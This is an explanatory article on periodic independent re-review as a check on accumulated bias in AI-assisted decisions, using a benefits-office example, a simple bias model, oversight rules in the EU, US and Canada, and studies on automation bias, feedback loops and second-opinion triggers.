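# Periodic independent re-review as a check on accumulated bias in AI-assisted decisions

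## What a periodic independent re-review is

Periodic independent re-review is a check on repeated AI-assisted decisions about the same case. At fixed intervals, or when the case crosses some threshold, a person who has not worked on it judges it from the beginning. The check exists because each decision tends to start from the last one, so an early error can persist for a long time without anyone making a new mistake.

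Suppose a benefits office renews 1,000 claims every month. For each claim, a caseworker sees last month's decision and a new recommendation from an AI system, then renews, changes or stops the payment. In January, a caseworker misreads a payslip and enters a one-off bonus as regular monthly pay, which reduces the claimant's payment by $60. In February, the AI system uses the recorded income figure and recommends the same reduced payment. The recommendation matches last month's decision because both rely on the misread payslip, but to the caseworker they look like two separate pieces of evidence, and she renews the claim. By April, three earlier decisions have used the wrong figure, and the payslip is further back in the file.

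Suppose that at each renewal the caseworker has a one-in-ten chance of noticing the mistake. The chance that it survives *n* renewals is then 0.9 to the power *n*, or 53% after six renewals and 28% after twelve. A claimant whose mistake survives all twelve has been underpaid thirteen times by the following January and has lost $780. A constant one-in-ten chance may well be too optimistic, since caseworkers probably check a figure that colleagues have approved eleven times less closely than a new one.

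Each renewal in this office is an AI-assisted decision, meaning that a person makes it after seeing an AI system's recommendation, score or draft. One monthly round is a decision cycle. The caseworker is the first decision-maker, the person whose decision someone else may later re-review. The AI recommendation makes her prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. She is also prone to anchoring, the influence of a value or conclusion seen first on later judgements, and January's decision is the anchor. Accumulated bias is error in one direction that persists or grows because later decisions start from earlier ones.

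Official texts often use "automation bias" more loosely. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, also uses the term for the way a system's outputs frame the options and nudge people towards a conclusion. The narrower sense is easier to test, because it requires a case in which the recommendation is wrong and the person could have known. The briefing cites one such experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. This is good evidence of automation bias in a single reading, but the experiment didn't test the benefits office's problem, in which a wrong reading becomes the starting point for the next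 month's.

A re-review is a new judgement of the whole case by a person or another AI system that took no part in the earlier judgements. The re-reviewer has to go back to the payslip, because checking only whether February's payment follows from the income on record would miss an error in that income. The re-reviewer also has to be new to the case, because a caseworker who goes back over her own file, however carefully, has her earlier conclusion in mind.

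### The four working parts

Every re-review needs a trigger, the rule that decides when a case goes to the re-reviewer. The benefits office could send each claim once a year, or about 83 a month. It could also send claims that show a warning sign. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert a human operator when, for instance, income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. That rule is sensible, but it would miss the bonus if the caseworker's entry were the only income figure in the system, because there would be no other figure to compare it with.

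Then the office has to choose the re-reviewer and decide what to show them. A re-reviewer who opens the caseworker's screen will see the same two matching figures. The office can hide the earlier decision, the AI output or both, a practice known as blinding. Blinding only helps if the re-reviewer has other evidence to examine. If they receive the typed income figure without the payslip, they will repeat the error even though they are working independently.

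Suppose the re-reviewer does open the payslip and concludes that the payment should be $60 higher, while the caseworker stands by her decision. The office can settle the disagreement by letting the re-reviewer's judgement prevail or by sending the claim to arbitration, where a third person or a panel decides. Either way, the re-reviewer must have some means of acting on a disagreement. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

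The last part is correcting past decisions, which is easy to forget. Raising the claimant's payment in July doesn't correct the payments from January to June. Unless somebody also changes the income figure in the record, the AI system will recommend the old amount again in August. Other claims may need fixing too, since a caseworker who mistook one bonus for regular pay may have made the same mistake elsewhere. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asks organisations for processes that support "a re-review or overturning of decisions" and gives the example of a single rogue human reviewer. It also asks them to log each human review decision and the considerations behind it. Without such a log, the caseworker's office would struggle to find out which claims she had handled and why she decided as she did.

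### Three checks that people take for a re-review

Errors can get through even when a person approves every AI output, which many organisations would count as a human check. At the benefits office, the caseworker had to approve the output and missed the error. The EDPS is generally sceptical of this arrangement. If someone accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the decision amounts to an automated one, which the scholar Ben Wagner has called "quasi-automation". Operators may also avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it proves right. The briefing's example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation and frequently followed the tool. That alone is little evidence that they weren't checking,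 since officers would also follow a tool that was usually right. For the same reason, a record of human approvals doesn't show whether the humans were checking.

The ICO tries to make approval more of a check by asking for reviewers with manageable caseloads, suitable training, and enough independence to challenge decisions and influence senior management. These demands are worthwhile, but independence here means authority and reporting lines, so a caseworker could have it and still be reviewing a claim she has already renewed eleven times.

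An appeal also brings a fresh look at a single case, sometimes by a person with no earlier part in it, but the affected person has to request the appeal. The claimant who is $60 short has to notice the shortfall, suspect an error and decide that an appeal is worth the trouble, and she may not know that an AI system had a part in the decision. If she were receiving $60 too much, she would have little reason to complain. Appeals therefore turn up errors that hurt claimants far more often than errors that favour them. A re-review on a fixed schedule covers both kinds of error and includes people who never complain.

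An audit of the AI system tests the model. Confusing a re-review with this kind of audit does the most harm, because "independent review" in official documents usually means something close to an audit. The ICO's guidance describes the usual parts of such testing: a sampling method and sample size, target accuracy rates, and a tolerance for error. The benefits office's system could easily pass, because it computed the right payment for the income figure it received. The error was in the record, and an auditor who scored the system's recommendations against the same record would count this one as correct. But an audit might clearly show a slight bias against part-time workers across 1,000 claims, which a re-reviewer looking at one file might not see.

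### What the EU, the United States and Canada already require

Governments have written parts of this remedy into their rules, but none of the three sets of provisions below requires individual cases to be reviewed again on a schedule. The duties that concern a single case apply either before a decision takes effect or only after the affected person acts, while the duties that recur on a schedule concern the system.

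The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to a second judgement of the individual case. Article 14(5), as consolidated at 27 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database. An organisation using such a system may not act or decide on the basis of a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because authorities in those areas are likely users of these systems.

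The word "separately" suggests some independence between the two people, but the Act doesn't require an outsider. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. They check the match before anyone acts on it, and Article 14(5) doesn't require anyone to review it again later. The article also doesn't cover a benefits office that renews claims from income records.

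The duty also does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies Article 14 to this class of systems from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market or in service before then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must take the steps needed to comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change. The Commission's consolidated text marks no change to the wording of Article 14.

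American federal policy covers a case almost identical to the running example. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office numbered M-25-21, set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services, among other things. Vought presumes that AI used to determine continued eligibility for ongoing benefits is high-impact, though an official can document why a particular use isn't. Agencies had 365 days from April 2025 to document that they follow the practices, and they must stop using AI that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice that would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical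 operations. The memorandum replaced M-24-10, and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, was still treating it as the successor guidance in 2026. It binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to a state or city benefits office.

Vought requires an independent review of the impact assessment that an agency must complete before it deploys a high-impact system. The assessment covers matters such as the system's purpose, data quality and effects on civil rights. Someone in the agency who was not involved in development checks it for concerns or gaps, and any comments go to the official who signs for the risk. Agencies must update the assessment periodically. They must also carry out testing and "periodic human review of AI use cases, where feasible", to look for adverse impacts. A use case is something like "recommending renewals", so one review covers all 1,000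 claims. For single claims, Vought gives people affected by an AI-enabled decision timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. The claimant with the misread payslip can use that route if she notices the missing $60.

Canada requires more outside scrutiny of the system than the American memorandum does. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers tools that make or support administrative decisions about clients, including AI recommendations to caseworkers. Departments first complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. The score places a project on a scale from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact). From level 2 upwards, the department must commission a peer review and publish it, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into production. The Government of Canada's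 *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for at least one expert at levels 2 and 3, and at least two experts and two independent reports at level 4. The guide treats earlier involvement in the system's design as a possible conflict of interest and advises departments to choose outside reviewers. It suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

The scheduled checks in the Canadian rules also apply to the system rather than to single cases. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in a version that predates the latest amendment, required departments to review and update the impact assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changed, and to monitor the system's outcomes on a schedule for unintended results. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendment of 24 June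 2025 strengthened testing and monitoring, and the scheduled review of the assessment remains. For single cases, the earlier version required a human to make the final decision at the two highest impact levels and gave clients whatever recourse was available to challenge a decision. A Canadian benefits office could have two expert reports on its website, an up-to-date assessment, and all these duties met without anyone other than the caseworker having to open the file with the payslip until the claimant complained.

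## How bias builds up when decisions rest on earlier ones

The misread payslip costs the claimant $60 every month, so her total loss grows while the monthly error stays the same. Other biases grow from one cycle to the next. A caseworker who reads slightly harsh recommendations all day may become harsher herself, and the office may then use her decisions to train its next AI system. The term "accumulated bias" covers both cases. The effect of a re-review depends on how much of the bias comes from earlier decisions and how much is new each month.

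### A simple model of the build-up

One equation can describe both a bias that persists and a bias that grows:

bias next cycle = *a* × bias now + *s*

Here *a* is the share of the existing bias that carries over into the next decision, and *s* is the bias the AI system adds in each cycle. Let the bias be the average underpayment per claim, in dollars, across the benefits office's 1,000 claims. Suppose the caseworkers correct a fifth of the existing error each month, so *a* = 0.8, and the AI system's recommendations add $1 per claim, so *s* = 1. Starting from zero, the bias is $1 after the first month, $1.80 after the second and $2.44 after the third. Its growth slows because the caseworkers correct more as the error gets larger. The bias levels off at $5, where they remove as much as the AI system adds. In general, it levels off at *s* / (1 − *a*), as long as *a* is below 1.

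Now suppose that a re-review clears the whole bias after every sixth cycle.

| Decision cycle | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias without re-review | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Bias with re-review after every sixth cycle | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

With the re-review, the bias climbs from 1 to 3.7, drops, and climbs again. It averages about 2.5, half the level it would settle at without the re-review. These numbers are illustrative, and a real office would have to estimate its own.

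The re-review removes the bias carried over from earlier decisions, but it doesn't change *s*. The AI system adds another $1 per claim in the month after the re-review, as it did in the month before. Even a re-review after every cycle would leave an average bias of $1, because the AI system adds its bias before the re-reviewer sees the claim. To reduce the bias further, the office has to fix the AI system or change how caseworkers use it.

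The calculation also assumes a perfect re-reviewer. If the re-reviewer shares some of the caseworkers' errors and clears only half the bias each time, the bias eventually varies between 2.7 and 4.2, with an average of about 3.6. An office that expects re-review to halve its average bias could therefore reduce it by little more than a quarter.

Whether bias grows depends on *a*. At *a* = 0, every decision starts afresh and the bias equals *s* every month. At *a* = 1, caseworkers catch nothing and the bias rises by *s* each month without limit. Above 1, existing bias would grow even if the AI system added no more. In the misread payslip example, there is no new bias, so *s* = 0, and the chance of noticing the mistake is one in ten, so *a* = 0.9. Across many claims with the same mistake, the average shortfall would shrink every month, but each claimant's own shortfall would stay the same until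 her mistake was caught.

Most research on automation bias has tested only whether automated advice sways people's decisions, which an experiment can detect with one decision per person. Detecting whether the bias grows requires measuring the same people, or the same chain of decisions, repeatedly.

### How hard the AI system pushes

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in images of tissue were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

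The experts moved their estimates a long way towards the AI system's. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI system's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier figure a weight of 0.55. If an expert had put an image at 20% and the AI system put it at 40%, those weights would give a final estimate of about 29%, leaving aside the model's constant term. A shift of that size can matter because direct DNA sequencing requires about 25% tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong estimate when the AI system was wrong. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to correct a wrong estimate.

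The countdown raised the AI system's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful switches both with and without the countdown. The average miss in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points with the countdown, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

There are reasons to read these figures cautiously. Giving good advice about half the weight is often sensible, and the AI system's help reduced the experts' average distance from the true percentage from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The study also had no group that judged the images twice without AI. People rarely give the same estimate twice, and their second attempt will tend to be closer to any reasonably accurate figure, whether or not they have seen it, so some of the 38 switches and part of the 0.44 would probably have appeared anyway. However, the experts still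 moved towards the AI system's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less strongly, and that is harder to defend as sensible use of advice.

The experiment collected a single AI-aided estimate per image, so it measured only a one-off effect. The AI system also erred in both directions. Such errors partly cancel when an organisation averages over many cases, but not within one patient's file, where a single estimate that is too high can become the starting point for all later decisions.

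In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether people push back against an AI system when they know it is biased. They ran the experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. They first had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people as applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of the professionals, 460 chose alone, 474 had recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had recommendations from a "generic" one that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a smaller extent, Germans. The professionals who used it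 had read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals using the generic system followed it as often as others followed the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent its discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias. The professionals preferred applicants of their own nationality, German or Italian, and overrode the fair system in ways that fitted this preference. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's in-house policy research group, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

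That conclusion holds, but automation bias is not the only possible cause. The professionals earned more when their chosen applicant performed well, and the generic system was more accurate than the fair one (about 91% versus 85%), so some may have knowingly followed it for the money. The follow-up interviews support this explanation, since participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A caseworker at the benefits office has no such bonus, but she may have a monthly target, and accepting the recommendation is the fastest way to meet it. In either case, the person who was supposed to correct for the push passed it on. Because every pair was a new case, this experiment, too, measured the push only in single decisions, not how much of it remains in the next cycle.

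### Within one case

A caseworker who doubts last month's conclusion has to reopen a decision that a colleague has already approved, so she needs a stronger reason to disagree than she would have needed in January. If she renews the decision instead, she adds another approval to the record, and the next caseworker needs an even stronger reason. American intelligence analysts built up their judgements about Iraq's weapons in a similar way before the 2003 war, basing new judgements on earlier ones.

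Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They draw on earlier research in which people placed more undue trust in a system when its output was harder to verify. In that research, a more accurate system could also make the problem worse, because users stopped examining it. Both conditions are likely at a late renewal, when the payslip is many pages back and the caseworker has seen the AI system get most claims right for months.

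Experiments that follow one case through a series of AI-assisted renewals are hard to find, so the size of *a* for this route is largely guesswork. The closest evidence comes from chains of AI judgements about songs. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, ran 168,480 agents on 13 language models. Each agent chose four songs from a list of 48 titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some runs, but not others, agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, and each new recommendation added one to the count shown to the next agent.

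Early choices influenced later ones. For all 13 models, when the list put the most popular songs first, the recommendations of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who judged without seeing the counts did. Hashemi and colleagues then compared the first half of each run with the second to see whether popularity moved closer to this independent appeal. On average, it hardly moved when the list was in order of popularity. When they applied the same test to an older experiment in which people chose songs to download, popularity was closer to independent appeal in the second half of 15 of the 16 runs.

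The human result suggests that accumulation isn't inevitable. People who could listen to the songs kept adding their own judgement, and enough of it got through to pull the rankings back, which is what *a* below 1 means in practice. But the comparison with AI is imperfect, because people heard music while the agents read lyrics, and people decided for themselves how many songs to sample. More capable models also strayed less from independent judgement, so the gap may narrow. A case file also differs from a tally of recommendations, because it usually contains one earlier conclusion and the caseworker may have no new evidence to set against it.

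### Across cases

A reviewer's recent decisions can affect an unrelated case. Suppose a caseworker stops payment on ten claims in a row. She may expect the eleventh to fail as well and read it more severely. Or the eleventh may look good compared with the previous ten, and she may let through something she would otherwise have questioned. In both cases the result depends on the claim's place in her queue.

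Echterhof, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, looked for this effect in admissions to a graduate programme at a large American university. Their data covered 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers, in 5,814 sequences. The reviewers had no AI advice. The number of applicants a reviewer had rejected since last admitting one had a correlation of −0.25 with the next decision, so a longer run of rejections went with a lower chance of admission. They also trained a classifier without information about the order of the files. After more than 15 rejections in a row, the reviewers' decisions became more likely to differ from the classifier's predictions.

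The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A strict reviewer has long runs of rejections and is likely to reject the next applicant too, whether or not the earlier files influence her. Reviewers could also read the files in any order, so weak applications may have been clustered. The direction of the effect is uncertain too. Echterhof and colleagues introduce their work with a borderline applicant who is admitted because the previous files were so weak, which is the opposite of what a negative correlation suggests.

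Their second experiment controlled the order of the reviews. Ninety online workers read product reviews and made 3,570 decisions about whether the products interested them. With the reviews in random order, the correlation was −0.22. When an algorithm chose the next review to counteract the worker's recent decisions, agreement with the original reviewers' ratings rose by 7%. This is better evidence that order matters, though the stakes were trivial and a worker can reasonably lack interest in a product that someone else liked.

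Correcting decisions afterwards helped much less with the admissions data. Echterhof and colleagues adjusted the decisions that a statistical model marked as probably anchored. Agreement with the admissions committee's final verdict rose by about 2%, and the correlation moved only from −0.25 to −0.24. Even that gain is hard to interpret, because the committee relied on the reviewers' ratings and the model had learned from the committee.

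This kind of anchoring within a single sitting doesn't necessarily accumulate, because lenient decisions at one time may offset harsh ones at another. It becomes accumulated bias when a later decision on the same claim starts from an earlier harsh one. An office that sorts its queue the same way every month could make this worse, because each claimant's case would always come after the same person's. A re-reviewer who reads 83 claims a month will also have runs of approvals and corrections, and being new to a claim doesn't stop the previous one from influencing their decision.

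### Between the person and the AI system

The strongest evidence that bias can grow comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), which reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time, a small but real bias.

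Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on those answers. It classified 65.33% of new arrays as "more sad". The same kind of network, trained on the correct answers, was 96% accurate and showed almost no bias, so the first network's bias came from the human data.

A new group of people then worked with the biased network. They first judged 150 arrays alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For the next 300 arrays, each participant gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time, which is ordinary advice-taking, the one-off effect again. The more important change was in their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that array. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.72% in the first block with the network to 61.44% in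 the last. It averaged 56.3% over all blocks, a large effect by the usual standards in psychology (*d* = 0.84, a shift of 0.84 standard deviations).

The participants had learned the network's bias and were applying it before the network gave its answer. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's did not become more biased. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the network was another person, their bias still rose, but by less. So part of the effect came from the network's consistent bias, and part from the belief that it was an AI system. People who worked with an accurate AI system became more accurate, which suggests they were learning from whatever the system showed them.

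von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, found a similar drift in a more realistic task. Forty-six people without medical training read lists of symptoms and chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue fever, with information that dengue was very rare in Europe. Each participant worked through 60 cases with an AI system trained on balanced data and 60 with one trained mostly on dengue cases. With the dengue-heavy system, participants' first answers moved towards dengue as the trials went on, before they saw the advice. With the balanced system, their dengue and influenza answers both became less common.

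Many of these participants seemed to distrust the biased system. When they were wrong and it was right, they switched to its answer only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced system. Their first answers still drifted towards dengue. If that result is sound, a caseworker could reject most of an AI system's recommendations and still pick up its bias. However, the sample was small, and von Felten and colleagues treat the analysis of change over time as exploratory because they added it after registering their plan.

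Neither experiment shows how long the learned bias lasts. In Glickman and Sharot's study, people who worked without the network became less biased from one block to the next, but those blocks came before any contact with the network, so they don't show that a bias learned from it fades. Judging faces in half a second also leaves people unusually dependent on any hint they can get, whereas a caseworker has firmer evidence, such as a payslip.

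The effect matters for re-review because the bias is now in the caseworker as well as in the file. A re-reviewer can correct the claim, but the next month the same caseworker will approach it with the habits she has learned. In the model, *s* therefore rises over time, because some of the push comes from her. The table above would then understate the bias, which would climb faster after each re-review than after the one before.

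### Through the training data

Bias builds up most slowly through training data. Caseworkers decide claims, the office stores the decisions, and a developer uses them as examples of correct answers when training the next AI system. The new system recommends what caseworkers used to do. Caseworkers mostly accept its recommendations, and those decisions become examples for the system after that. One bonus misread as regular pay among thousands of claims would make little difference, but if caseworkers made that mistake habitually, the system would learn to make it too, including for claimants whose own caseworkers never had.

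Baumann's doctoral thesis at the University of Zurich, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), classifies feedback loops of this sort and explains how they can amplify bias over time. It also describes a Dutch system for detecting childcare benefit fraud that disproportionately targeted low-income families and minorities, and the Australian "robodebt" system, which miscalculated benefit overpayments and pursued people for the money. Both systems did serious harm, but neither description shows that the bias grew from one model to the next. Robodebt looks more like a constant bias, in which a system repeats the same kind of miscalculation for many people.

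The human answers used to train Glickman and Sharot's network leaned 3 percentage points towards "more sad", and after one round of training the network leaned 15. To find out why, Glickman and Sharot trained it again on artificial labels. When the labels were accurate apart from a 3-point tilt, the network reproduced the tilt without increasing it. When the labels were random apart from the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. A network will exploit the tilt if the labels offer little else to learn, because guessing the more common answer improves its score.

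For the benefits office, then, the consistency of past decisions matters as much as their average bias. If caseworkers treat similar claims very differently, a small bias could become a large one in the next system. An accuracy test might not reveal it. The network trained on human answers was right 66% of the time and the people 63%, so the network was slightly more accurate even with five times the bias.

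This is evidence that bias grows over one step, from people to network. Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second network on answers from people the first had influenced, so their experiment doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing, level off or shrink. In a real office, that would depend on how often the developer retrains the system and how much outside information, such as tax records, goes into the training examples.

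Re-review could interrupt this route, provided the corrections reach the training data. If the re-reviewer raises the claimant's payment but the developer trains on the caseworkers' original decisions, the next system will still learn from the error. With one re-review per claim each year, covering all 1,000 claims would take twelve months, so a system retrained in June would still learn from hundreds of claims that no re-reviewer had opened.

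## When the re-review happens: fixed intervals, confidence thresholds and random samples

The benefits office can't re-review most of its 1,000 claims each month, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to check. It can re-review claims at fixed intervals, when there is a warning sign such as low confidence, or at random. Each method misses different errors. Most of the evidence on which errors each one misses comes from medicine, where experienced second readers are often hard to find.

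### Fixed intervals

A fixed interval needs only a date or a counter, and it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a mistake. If the office re-reviews each claim once a year, about 83 a month, an error can last at most twelve months before a new person opens the file.

The schedule does not account for risk. If one claim in ten contains an error, about 75 of the 83 monthly re-reviews will find nothing to correct. Meanwhile, a mistake that a caseworker makes just after a re-review will stay uncorrected for almost a year. The average wait is six months, over which the claimant with the $60 monthly shortfall loses $360. A shorter interval reduces that loss but requires more re-reviews, so the best length depends on how the cost of a re-review compares with the harm of another month of error.

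Reviewers can set the interval in months or in decision cycles. The two are the same for monthly renewals, but some claims come up every week and others twice a year. Bias accumulates through decisions, so counting cycles fits it better. A calendar date makes more sense for facts that change whether or not anyone makes a decision, such as a claimant's health. Intervals can also be very short. For example, emergency departments have tested regular cross-checks between doctors.

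Schedules often fail because reviewers can't keep up. The law requires the US Social Security Administration (SSA) to periodically review people who receive disability benefits. In the 1990s the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the typical person awaiting a review had received benefits for at least eight years, and that their review was at least three years overdue. An agency with a backlog like that has to choose whom to review first, and that choice, rather than the schedule, then determines when a review happens. SSA chooses using a statistical model, which is a form of threshold.

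### What a confidence threshold catches

Under a threshold rule, a case goes to re-review when some measure crosses a set level. Suppose that 100 of the office's 1,000 decisions this month are wrong, and that the AI system gives each recommendation a confidence score. The office has time for 200 re-reviews, so it picks the 200 decisions with the lowest scores, which contain 60 of the errors. A re-reviewer who catches 80% of errors corrects 48 of them. A random sample of 200 decisions would contain about 20 errors, and the same re-reviewer would correct about 16.

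For the same amount of work, the threshold triples the number of corrections. But the re-reviewer never opens the 800 decisions with higher confidence scores, which contain the other 40 errors, two-fifths of the total. This happens even though the scores in this example are fairly good, since 30% of the flagged decisions are wrong and only 5% of the rest.

Repeating the re-review makes this worse. After the first round, the flagged group still contains 12 errors, all of which the re-reviewer has already missed once. If the scores stay the same and no new errors appear, next month's 200 flagged decisions will have an error rate of 6%, against 5% for the other 800, so the threshold will have lost nearly all its advantage. New errors would restore some of it, but the 40 errors in the high-confidence group would remain.

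### When confidence is misplaced

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so about 90% of recommendations with 90% confidence should be correct. Calibration matters most when the office sets a fixed cut-off. If the AI system reports 95% confidence on claims where it is right only 75% of the time, a rule to re-review everything below 90% will miss those claims. A rule to re-review the 200 lowest-scoring claims would still work if the system gave lower scores to the claims it was more likely to get wrong. It would also keep the workload constant, while the number of claims below a fixed cut-off can change from month to month.

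*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) sets out the condition for the ranking. Raising the confidence threshold never lowers the accuracy of the decisions at or above it if, and only if, for every pair of confidence levels *a* and *b*, with *a* below *b*, decisions between *a* and *b* are on average no more accurate than decisions above *b*. This is because raising the threshold from *a* to *b* removes the decisions in between, and the accuracy of the rest can fall only if the removed decisions were more accurate. Doku calls a breach of the condition an inversion zone. An office with an inversion zone would re-review sound claims while worse ones stayed above the threshold.

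Whether accuracy rises steadily with the confidence threshold seems to depend on why the system is uncertain. Doku tested confidence scores on film ratings, online shopping and hospital triage. When the uncertainty came from missing data, such as a new user with few ratings, accuracy rose almost steadily. When people's tastes had changed over time, scores based on the number of past ratings worked poorly. In the film data, accuracy fell three times as the threshold rose, as often as when cases were left out at random. Scores that used recent behaviour, or disagreement among several models, reduced this to one or two falls. These are small counts from one dataset, and film recommendations are very different from benefits decisions.

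The distinction still fits the payslip well. A system that becomes more confident as it sees more consistent records would be more confident about the claimant's income in December than in February, because it would have seen the same wrong figure ten more times. Accumulated bias can therefore push a claim further above the confidence threshold each month. Training a system to flag unusual claims may not help. Doku trained classifiers to recognise cases with unusually large prediction errors, and their score fell from 0.71 to about 0.62 on new data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

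Instead, the office could ask the caseworker how sure she is. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) tested how informative such an answer is in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*. They reanalysed data from 102 radiologists who judged up to 109 mammograms twice, at least three months apart, and from 13 physicians who did the same with 300 images of the lower spine. Follow-up later established the correct diagnoses. The radiologists typically changed their minds on 21% of the mammograms and the physicians on 13% of the spine images.

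Experts were less confident and more likely to change their answer on cases where other experts disagreed with each other, whether the majority was right or wrong. When most of the evidence in an image pointed to the wrong diagnosis, experts tended to agree on it confidently. Re-review triggered by personal doubt will therefore catch cases that split experts but miss those that mislead nearly all of them. Doubt was still a useful signal overall because most cases in both datasets weren't misleading.

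Disagreement between the caseworker and the AI system could also trigger a re-review, but it too can miss errors that both of them make. In the model that Litvinova and colleagues use, the chance that an expert gives two different answers to the same case is 2*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of a correct answer. The formula also gives the chance that two equally skilled experts disagree when they judge independently. Two experts will disagree 18% of the time whether nine in ten experts get the case right or nine in ten get it wrong.

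The problem is worse because the caseworker and the AI system aren't independent. In February, they agreed because both relied on the misread income figure. People can also pick up a system's bias, as in the experiments on faces and dengue fever, so a disagreement trigger could send fewer cases to re-review as the bias grew. The caseworker should at least record her answer before she sees the recommendation. Otherwise the trigger would fire only when she was willing to override the system.

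### Twelve rules for a second opinion

The most detailed comparison of triggers comes from breast pathology. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) used 115 pathologists' readings of slides from 240 breast biopsies. Each pathologist independently read one of four sets of 60 and classified each biopsy as benign without atypia, atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) or invasive cancer. Three experienced pathologists had agreed on a reference diagnosis for each case.

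Elmore and colleagues simulated the second opinions by combining, for each biopsy, the readings of every possible trio of pathologists, more than five million combinations in all. If the rule called for a second opinion and the first two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the third decided between them, and if all three differed, the simulation used the middle diagnosis.

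One of the twelve rules required a second opinion on every case. Three were based on the first diagnosis and required a second opinion only for invasive cancer, for DCIS or invasive cancer, or for atypia and anything more serious. Five were based on the first pathologist's answers about the case, each with a different trigger: the case was borderline, it was difficult, the pathologist wanted a second opinion, laboratory policy required one, or either of the last two applied. The remaining three required a second reader for every case but varied the readers' experience.

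With one reader, 24.7% of the diagnoses were wrong. Getting a second opinion on every case reduced this to 18.1%. Getting one only when the pathologist wanted it or policy required it reduced the error rate to 19.2%, which is five-sixths of the improvement. The pathologists wanted a second opinion on 35% of their readings, so a selective rule based on their doubts can save a lot of work without losing much accuracy.

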